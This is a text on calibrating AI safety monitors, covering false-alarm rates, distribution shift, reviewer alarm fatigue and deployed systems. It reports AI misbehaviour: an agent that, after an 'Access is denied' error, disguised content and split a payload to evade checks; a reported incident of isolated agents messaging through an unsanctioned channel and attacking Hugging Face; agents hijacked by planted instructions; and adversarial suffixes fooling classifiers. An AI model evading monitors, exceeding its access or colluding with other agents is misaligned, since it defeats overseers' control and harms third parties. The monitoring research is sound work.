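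The scores must also be fine-grained. If an LLM judge gives 2% of harmless traces its maximum score, no threshold can produce a false positive rate between 0 and 2%. In Karne's study of seven monitors, the scores of gpt-oss-safeguard bunched so closely near 1 that its threshold was within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise decided some verdicts, and 17–25% of verdicts changed between runs.

### Control on average

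Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a monitor that scores a model's output step by step as the model writes. Low scores indicate danger, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step that scores below a threshold λ. If one or more steps of a harmless output score below λ, the output counts as one false alarm.

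Let R(λ) be the share of n harmless outputs in the calibration set that would raise an alarm. The method picks the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. The extra 1/(n + 1) treats the next output as if it were already a false alarm. With 59 harmless outputs and ε at 5%, the rule allows two false alarms in the calibration set, since 2/60 + 1/60 is exactly 5%.

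The result is a false alarm rate of at most 5% on average over many possible calibration sets, but any one set can give a threshold with a higher rate. If two false alarms are allowed among 59 calibration examples, the true rate will be above 5% for about 43% of calibration sets. The order-statistic rule allows none among 59, which reduces that share to below 5%.

| Allowed false positive rate | Harmless units needed for control on average | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
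|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets is of limited use to an operator who sets one threshold from a single calibration set and uses it for months. It suits a company that recalibrates every week and cares about the yearly total.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of control on detecting wrong answers in mathematical reasoning and on detecting harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but how many problems the monitor caught depended on the score. On one harmful-content dataset, with a detector fine-tuned on data of the same kind, it caught nearly all of them. On conversations from human attackers, scored by Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80%. On maths problems with a false alarm limit of about 30%, replacing the external verifier with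 the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, reduced the share of wrong answers caught from over 90% to about half.

The limits in these experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, all too high for the imagined monitor. The method doesn't depend on the limit, but the experiments don't show how many problems a monitor would still catch at 0.01%.

### Ten known problems

The same technique can limit misses instead if the developer calibrates on problematic traces and picks the smallest λ that keeps the miss rate within the limit. With only ten known problems, the term 1/(n + 1) is 1/11, so the technique cannot guarantee an average miss rate below 9.1%. Guaranteeing even 9.1% requires a threshold that catches all ten, so the number of false alarms depends on the problem that is hardest to catch.

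Sensitivity is just as hard to measure. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 known problems has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. In the imagined traffic, it could be catching anywhere from 44 to 97 of the day's 100 problems. Even if it catches all 10 known problems, the interval extends down to 69%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 80% takes roughly 250 known problems.

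How the ten problems were found also matters. If reviewers found them by reading the monitor's alerts, the monitor will seem to catch everything, because the set can't include problems that raised no alert. A random sample avoids this, but the developer would have to read about 100,000 traces to find ten problems.

Having a language model write 1,000 variations on the ten real problems adds little evidence about how often the monitor catches problems. The monitor tends to catch or miss variations on one incident together, so the 1,000 are still closer to ten independent cases, and they contain no kind of problem that the original ten lacked. If the monitor catches 800 of them, the usual formula gives an interval of only about 2.5 points either side of 80%, which is too narrow. Synthetic traces are more useful for training detectors and finding weaknesses. If there are only ten real problems,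 they are better saved for the final test.

### One check or a whole task

A monitor often checks an agent many times during one task, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt the work. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% in ten checks (1 − 0.95^10) and about 64% in twenty.

Checks within a task usually overlap because they read much of the same text, and this overlap changes the total just as it does under the OR rule. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that with ten checks at 5% each, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks will be interrupted from the rate per check alone, however precisely it is measured.

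The developer can fix this by calibrating on whole tasks, applying the order-statistic rule to the highest score from each harmless task. This accounts for the overlap. The 59 units must then be 59 separate tasks, so ten checks on each of six tasks are not enough. For the imagined monitor, certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per task takes about 30,000 harmless tasks.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

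Gao combined these requirements and tested monitors in four settings. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In the second, it predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. In the third, it predicted whether an agent would carry out planted instructions that it read during tasks from the AgentDojo collection. In the fourth, it predicted whether an agent working in a browser would fail its task.

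Each setting had a monitor that read text, one that read activations, and one that combined the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate data, for false positive rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and didn't change them afterwards. The last three columns give the share of positive cases caught at the 5% threshold.

| Setting | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC, both signals | Text | Activations | Both |
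|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Hijacked agent | 100 | 0.799 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Combining the signals clearly helped with high-stakes requests, where the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more than text alone (95% interval 15 to 43). The text monitor there used only word features, so the result doesn't show a gain over an LLM judge. For refusals, the joint monitor beat text by 11 points, but so did activations alone, so adding text didn't help. Part of the refusal test set also appeared in the training data, though a gain of 8 points remained on requests that didn't. At the 10% threshold, the gain over text shrank to 4 points for refusals and 8 points for high-stakes requests, and the high-stakes gain was no longer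 distinguishable from chance.

Only 69 harmless requests were available for calibration, so the 5% threshold for high-stakes requests had to be set at the highest harmless score. In the test, the joint monitor then flagged 0.7% of harmless requests, far below the permitted 5%. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more problems. The browser setting had only 23 harmless units, while a 5% threshold requires 59 and a 10% threshold requires 29. Gao's monitor therefore raises no alerts there, and Gao rightly does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

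Another monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts by the hijacked agent. At its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold must have been above every score in the test. The monitor ranked the attempts well, but the calibration data had set the threshold too high. At the 10% threshold it caught 4 of the 38.

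The monitor that read activations at the last token failed in the other direction. Its 10% threshold came with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but it raised false alarms on 18.7% of the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%. The user tasks differed between the two sets, and this was apparently enough to cause the failure. A confidence bound of this kind accounts for sampling error, but not for a change in the monitor's inputs.

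Gao's way of counting cases made this setting harder. The agent tried each case ten times, and an alert on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. In 31 of the 38 positive cases, the agent also made at least one harmless attempt, so a monitor that correctly detected a dangerous situation could produce both a catch and a false alarm in the same case. An operator might not consider that false alarm a wasted alert. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% threshold, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

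Gao required a monitor to catch 80% of positive cases at both thresholds, and none did. The hijacked-agent test had only 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it used a single 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack. This is too little evidence to show that activation monitors fail in general. Still, the monitors performed poorly even with a generous 5% false-alarm limit, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in the imagined traffic.

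In the refusal setting, Gao also tried training a monitor specifically for low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach aimed at a 5% false positive rate did much worse, catching 57% instead of 72%. Choosing a monitor by AUROC can therefore favor the worse one, but there isn't yet a dependable replacement for AUROC in training.

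### When the traffic changes

Even ordinary differences between groups of users can change the false positive rate. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Flagging 1% there required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts and missed more requests. Of the 344 requests that a model answered only when they were softly worded, the guard model WildGuard missed 177 at its WildChat threshold and 258 at the stricter one.

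Both collections contain conversations between people and chatbots, though WildChat has a smaller share of English and many LMSYS prompts have markers in place of personal data. In the imagined traffic, a shift of this size would increase false alarms from 10,000 a day to between 20,000 and 36,000.

An operator can notice such a change without any labels. Suppose a monitor with a certified false-alarm rate of 0.01% starts raising 2,000 alerts a day. At most about 100 of them should be false, so either the harmless traffic has changed or there are far more problems than usual. Reading 50 of the alerts will normally show which. A drop in sensitivity is harder to notice, because a monitor that has stopped catching problems raises only slightly fewer alerts.

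Leong tested a more systematic method, which compares the latest scores with a stored reference set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 10% of the reference scores are above 0.3 but 35% of the last 100 scores are, D is at least 0.25. The detector reports a shift when D exceeds a limit set using unchanged traffic.

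In 800 simulated runs with four safety classifiers, Leong fed the detector 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of runs, the detector reported the shift after it happened and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. This was an easy test because the traffic changed completely at a single moment, mostly from harmless to harmful. Leong points out that the detector measures whether the scores changed, not whether the classifier became less accurate.

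Partial changes were harder to detect. In a simulation, at least 20% of the traffic had to change before the detector caught it in 80% of runs. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only a 4% change and took about 930 prompts to detect it. In the imagined traffic, 4% is 40,000 traces a day, so neither method would have a realistic chance of detecting a doubling of problematic traces from 100 to 200. Shift detectors can still reveal changes in the harmless traffic, which are what threaten the false positive rate.

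These detectors also need calibration. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the share of unchanged streams that set off the Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on a representative mixture lowered the share to 2.6%. CUSUM raised a false alarm on practically every stream in one run, but in another run of the same experiment the mixture made almost no difference.

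Leong tried to adapt to a known shift without collecting new labels, using a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The classifier returns a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label 90% of the time. For Llama Guard on paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 percentage points.

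The weights come from a second model that learns to tell old traffic from new. For three of the four classifiers, it told them apart perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight. The software reported no error. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers fixed this for Llama Guard and one other model on one type of shift, where Llama Guard's share recovered from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, and in theory reweighting can't correct that kind of change. For now, it is safer to label a fresh sample of harmless traffic and set the threshold again.

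A user or model that adapts its behaviour to the monitor also breaks the calibration, because its traces no longer come from the distribution on which the developer set the threshold. Leong studied a deliberate case, in which an algorithm added optimised strings of tokens to the end of harmful prompts until a classifier scored them as safe. To detect such prompts, Leong compared that classifier's scores with those of classifiers the algorithm hadn't targeted, and raised an alarm when the scores disagreed unusually strongly.

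| Extra classifiers, alarm if any disagrees | Attacks caught, of 49 | False positive rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best single one | 46 | 5% |
| Best pair | 48 | 9.8% |
| All three | 48 | 14.3% |

The last column follows from the OR rule, since 5% of clean inputs exceed each comparison's threshold. Leong didn't tighten the thresholds as classifiers were added or measure the combined false positive rate. The pair may therefore have made its two extra catches because it was allowed more false alarms, and the best single classifier might have made them too with a looser threshold. The third classifier caught nothing new and could only add false alarms.

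## How do false alarms change the work of human reviewers?

After a monitor raises an alert, a person usually has to read the trace and decide whether the problem is real. People make mistakes too, so an operator finds fewer problems than the monitor's sensitivity suggests. If S is the sensitivity and r is the share of flagged problems that reviewers recognise, then

share found = S × r

If a monitor flags 90% of problematic traces and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the operator finds 63% of all problematic traces. In the hypothetical traffic, with 100 problems a day, the monitor misses 10 and the reviewers dismiss another 27.

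Reviewers also confirm some false alarms. The monitor in this example raises about 10,000 of them a day, so reviewers who wrongly confirm 1% would report 100 problems that don't exist, along with the 63 real ones.

A lower threshold raises S but can lower r, because reviewers find real problems in a smaller share of alerts and have more reason to distrust the alerts.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

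People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on pictures without a tool when tools were rare.

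For a reviewer who reads only alerts, the relevant prevalence is the share of alerts that are real problems (the precision), rather than the base rate in all traffic. The monitor above has a precision of 0.9%, close to the lowest prevalence in the baggage experiment.

Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read during that time showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 (30%) of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected to find some.

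The second reading took place in a laboratory, so prevalence wasn't the only difference. But radiologists would presumably take more care with patients they believed were real, so carelessness in the clinic is an unlikely explanation. They also flagged fewer of the healthy cases in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the laboratory). This fits the idea that rarity makes people demand stronger evidence, although the difference could be due to chance.

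Even when alerts are fairly precise overall, one kind of problem can still be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-scanner game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see cheating could likewise miss rare cases of sabotage.

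### Crying wolf

Frequent false alarms also make people slower to act on an alarm, or less willing to act at all (the cry-wolf effect). Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting that all is well when there is no alarm).

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested compliance and reliance with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These faults occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 fault-free trials, so 56% of its alarms were true.

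| Group | Time to respond to a fault | Separation of faults from normal trials (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Alarm prone to misses | 0.37 s (when it sounded) | 2.61 |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

d′ measures how well people told the two kinds of trial apart, in standard deviations. It is like d, the gap between a detector's average scores in an earlier chapter. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, so they probably spent the extra time checking the gauge. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

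This alarm never missed a fault, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even when the alarm was silent, they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose alarm missed 32 of 40 faults watched the gauge more closely, but when the alarm did sound, they responded as quickly as the group with the perfect one.

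Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with a system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each grid, they saw either a red cue, which predicted a 3, or a green cue, which predicted none. In two groups, 90% of the green cues were right, but students relied on them only in the group where 95% of the red cues were right, not in the one where 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no measurable effect on how students responded to red ones.

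Fear of missing a target might explain the result better than the proposal that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. These students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so both errors were equally visible. The students also gave the cues too little weight. Following the less accurate cues without looking at the picture would have given a d′ of 1.93, but students who had both the cue and the picture reached only 1.64 in one block and 1.46 in another.

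People can also depend on an aid too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), reports that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than roughly 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Reliability here means overall accuracy, so the 75% figure is of little use when problems are rare.

### Alarms in hospitals

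Hospitals provide field evidence because bedside monitors sound alarms all day. According to *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire*, earlier studies counted 100 to 400 alarms per intensive-care bed per day, and about 80–99% of them were false. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* gives a similar range of 85–99%, which includes alarms that were correct but clinically insignificant. A monitor for AI systems can raise such alerts too, for instance when an agent breaks a rule but does no harm.

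Staff who hear this many alarms can become desensitised, which is called alarm fatigue. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. The correlation comes from only a few studies, and it doesn't show which causes the other, since exhausted nurses may find alarms harder to bear.

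The directly measured effect is smaller than the surveys might suggest. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, with about one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones. Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, but the delay was tiny for the most serious alarms. Staff can confirm an alarm and still misjudge it, so these times don't measure how many real emergencies staff dismissed.

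### From baggage and bedsides to AI traces

Some of these effects should be weaker for people who read AI traces. A written alert waits silently in a queue, so it doesn't interrupt other work or overload the senses. The students did better without their alarm, but reviewers are unlikely to do better without the monitor, because people can't read all of an AI system's traffic the way the students could watch one gauge.

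People searching for rare targets tend to stop too soon, and reviewers of agent logs probably do too, since a long log is easy to skim. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. Without any intervention, participants missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked at more than half of the ones they missed. A reviewer who reads only the last page of an agent's log could miss a deleted backup in the same way.

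Judging whether an agent meant to deceive is harder to compare with finding a tool in a picture. Whether reviewers later learn the truth also matters, and in this work they rarely do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people became more reluctant to report a target when it was rare and they received feedback on their answers. Without feedback, the shift was usually smaller or absent. In some studies where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they did the opposite, widening a category to include milder cases as it became rarer.

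Trace reviewers' standards may therefore drift in either direction. If real deception becomes rarer, reviewers could start to confirm needless apologies and vague summaries as deceptive. The monitor's precision would then seem steady even though reviewers had changed what they count as deceptive. Having them reread a fixed set of old traces every few months would reveal this drift.

### Missed problems never become labels

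A monitor's future training data often come from its reviewers' decisions. In the example at the start of this chapter, the day's 100 problems would leave these labels behind:

| What happened | Problems | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flagged it and a reviewer confirmed it | 63 | Problematic |
| The monitor flagged it and a reviewer dismissed it | 27 | Harmless |
| The monitor didn't flag it | 10 | None, or harmless by default |

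A monitor judged only by labels on the cases it flagged seems to catch everything. In medicine this is called verification bias, and it arises when only patients who test positive get the more thorough examination that could prove the test wrong.

Retraining can make the error worse. If the developer treats unflagged traces as harmless, the combiner trains on 37 mislabeled real problems a day. It may then score similar traces lower, so reviewers see and confirm even fewer of them.

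The remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged traces, but they have to read many when problems are rare. If a share q of the unflagged traces is problematic, people need to read about 3/q of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem.

| Monitor's sensitivity | Problems among a day's unflagged traces | Readings for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 (1 in 19,800) | 59,000 |
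| 90% | 10 (1 in 99,000) | 297,000 |
| 99% | 1 (1 in 990,000) | 2,970,000 |

At two minutes per trace, 297,000 readings would take one person about 9,900 hours, or five years of full-time work. That assumes the auditors recognise every problem, though problems would be far rarer in the traces they read than in those the reviewers read. If the auditors recognised only 27%, as the players in the scanner game did, they would need 1.1 million readings.

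Small audits can still detect a very bad monitor. For instance, finding no misses in 59,000 readings would be good evidence that the monitor's sensitivity is above 50%, provided the auditors read well. The same result from 10,000 readings would be very weak evidence, because it would happen about 90% of the time even with the 10 misses a day in the example.

An audit needs fewer readings if it samples more heavily from the traces that nearly raised an alert. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed problems are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged traces. About 19,000 random readings from that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer divides one by the probability that the audit would select the trace, for each problem found, and adds the results. For example, if auditors read one in ten traces from a group, each problem they find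 there counts as ten.

The audit should still include some low-scoring traces, because a calm, polite plan to deceive may score no higher than ordinary work. But if auditors read one low-scoring trace in 1,000, each problem they find there counts as 1,000 in the estimate of total problems. A single find can therefore dominate the estimate, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a measurement.

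### Making alerts easier to review

Grading alerts by severity seems to help reviewers respond quickly to urgent ones even when there are many alerts. In the Swedish emergency departments, the median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Johansson and colleagues estimated that 60 more alarms an hour would add about half a second for high-severity alarms and 12 seconds for low-severity ones. The study was observational, so other differences between quiet and busy hours may have contributed. Grading can also do harm, because a serious problem wrongly marked as minor will wait longer.

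Grouping duplicate alerts from the same task gives reviewers less to read without hiding any kind of alert. An agent that repeats one harmless command can trigger dozens of alerts in one task. Suppose the 9,999 false alerts came from 2,000 tasks and the 90 true ones from 60. Reviewers would then have 2,060 groups to read instead of 10,089 alerts, and 2.9% of the groups would contain a real problem, compared with 0.9% of the alerts. The share rises only if false alarms repeat more often than true ones. A reviewer who dismisses a group too quickly also discards every alert in it.

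Showing reviewers which detector fired tells them where to look. A reviewer can see within seconds that "steal" and "password" come from a security lesson, whereas an activation probe's score doesn't point to any particular text. Seeing the evidence can weaken the cry-wolf effect, but checking it takes time, as it apparently did for the students with the gauge. Reviewers may also check only the highlighted passage and miss a problem elsewhere in the trace.

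Researchers have tested inserted cases more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target to every 250 ordinary ones helped students find a larger share of the targets in the ordinary trials, without noticeably increasing false alarms. Most of the benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, rather than telling people whether they were right.

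In another of their experiments, participants searched for both T and O. When all the inserted targets were one kind, people found more of that kind but no more of the other. Inserting examples of cheating may therefore not help reviewers detect sabotage. The evidence from medical images is also less encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

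In the imagined queue, raising the share of real or realistic problems from 0.9% to 10% would take about 1,020 inserted cases a day, which would add a tenth to the reviewers' reading. Far fewer are enough to measure how well reviewers do. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting cases regularly as a quality check, and the 50 cancer cases they inserted were enough to place the radiologists' miss rate between about 18% and 45%. They used fictitious patient details and kept the cases out of official records. An operator would similarly have to make sure that confirming a test case doesn't suspend a real user's account.

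Other ways of making people search harder have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues' examples include making people wait before answering and showing them, as they search, which parts of a picture they haven't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target removed the prevalence effect, but the effect returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target.

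An LLM judge can make a larger difference by removing false alarms before anyone reads them. The next table shows how a shorter queue could affect the result, assuming the judge passes on 90% of the true alerts. It uses the recognition rates from the baggage experiment, with an interpolated value in the last row.

| Queue | Traces to read | Real problems in it | Precision | Recognised | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
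| All alerts | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 70% | 63 |
| After a judge that passes 1% of the false alarms | 181 | 81 | 45% | 93% | 75 |
| After a judge that passes 30% of the false alarms | 3,081 | 81 | 2.6% | about 75% | 61 |

The first judge discards nine real problems, but reviewers still find 12 more than before because they recognise more of those that remain. The second judge also discards nine, and the improvement in recognition is too small to make up for them, though reviewers do 7,000 fewer readings a day. When a judge discards nine real problems, reviewers must recognise at least 78% of the rest, up from 70%, to find more than before.

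Recognition rates for AI traces may be quite different, so an operator should measure them with inserted cases before and after adding the judge. Auditing the judge's discards also takes much less reading than auditing the rest of the traffic. The first judge discards 9,908 alerts a day, nine of them true, so about 3,300 random readings give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the true alerts it wrongly discarded.

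## What have deployed monitoring systems reported?

Most of the error rates so far come from test sets, where somebody knows the right answer for every trace. Companies that run monitors on live traffic tend to publish counts instead, such as the number of alerts in a quarter. These counts describe real use but rarely include an estimate of how many problems the monitor missed.

### OpenAI's coding agents

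OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. By March 2026, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work), according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor is an LLM judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and tool use, within 30 minutes after the agent finishes. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

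"Tens of millions" could mean 20 to 90 million, so the rate of moderate alerts was between about 0.001% and 0.005%. There were about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read. OpenAI counted alerts by conversation but traffic by trajectory, so if a conversation can contain several trajectories, the rate per conversation was higher. Anthropic's probe and classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic, at least ten times as much, but they were built to detect a different kind of harm.

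Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff who were provoking misbehaviour to test the system, so ordinary work produced fewer. Even if every alert were false, the false positive rate at this severity would be about 0.005%, below the 0.009% at which half of the imagined monitor's alerts would be true.

But a very strict threshold would produce the same low alert rate. In the imagined traffic, OpenAI's rate would give 11 to 50 alerts a day. Since that traffic contains 100 problems a day, the monitor would miss at least half of them even if every alert flagged a real problem. Nobody knows how many problems OpenAI's own traffic contains.

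OpenAI does offer some evidence about missed problems. It says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents that nobody had reported. The monitor could still miss many problems, because employees mostly notice conspicuous ones, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose there were 100 problems, 20 conspicuous and 80 subtle. If employees reported only conspicuous problems, and the monitor caught all 20 of the conspicuous ones and 20 of the subtle ones, both of OpenAI's statements would be true, but the monitor's sensitivity would be 40%.

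Employees' reports also don't show how well the monitor would work against an agent that was trying to evade it. One answer is that the agent would first have to work out how to evade it, and current models tend to do such planning in reasoning that the monitor can read. I find this plausible for elaborate attacks, but less convincing for the models in the first chapter that reasoned as if they were complying and then cheated in the output.

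OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents that tried to sabotage code changes, and the monitor's latest version made no mistakes. The company acknowledges that this test is easier than real deployment in several respects, and that it can't yet measure the false negative rate on open-ended traffic with confidence.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, is not monitored. That could be as many as 20,000 to 90,000 trajectories, far more than the number of moderate alerts. Agents in these setups may also behave unusually.

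An alert can be useful even when nobody knows the monitor's sensitivity. One flagged agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split a payload into small steps so that none looked wrong alone, then chose a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and changed them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

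Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) describes a much larger failure. The group, which campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, says that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test rather than doing ordinary coding work, so the monitor described in March may not have covered them. Even so, a reassuring alert count from one monitor does not rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere in the same company.

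### The bar for calling the police

When a monitor reads users' conversations, an alert can lead to a ban or a call to the police. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier but had not told the police.

*OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026) explained the company's decision to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to notify the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not notify the police, because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, some employees thought at the time that the messages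 pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert the police.

The account met the thresholds for review and for a ban, but not for referral. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because this one had already found the account. The case was a true positive for detecting rule-breaking but a false negative for deciding whom to report.

OpenAI also failed to detect the shooter's second account, despite having a system for recognising banned users who return. The company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public.

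O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account. O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so at least some of the revision apparently came before the shooting. The account still didn't reach the police until after the shooting. A lower threshold applies only to new cases unless somebody goes back to the old ones that fell just short. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to revise the criteria further, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

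According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026. The province alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the massacre, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. That allegation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of what its reviewers saw. The province also wants the conversation logs made public. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the old criteria were too strict or OpenAI misapplied them.

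A lower bar for referring accounts to the police might catch more attackers, but it also exposes more innocent people to the police. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent conversations in a year, and five of the users will attack someone. If the reviewers refer the 100 most alarming accounts, the police might hear about two of the five attackers and 98 other people. If they refer 2,000, the police might hear about four attackers and 1,996 others. Reporting two more attackers would then mean reporting 1,898 more people who were never going to attack anyone. The right choice depends on how one weighs misses against false alarms, a value judgment discussed in the chapter on thresholds. One terrible miss can't settle it, because an account of that miss leaves out the people whom a lower bar would have exposed.

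### Counting referrals

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't give the number of conversations or users. It claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the number is one billion, there was about one referral for every five million users.

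Without earlier figures, we can't tell whether the more flexible criteria increased referrals. Even with those figures, an increase could have come from a lower threshold, a better detector, more users or more violence.

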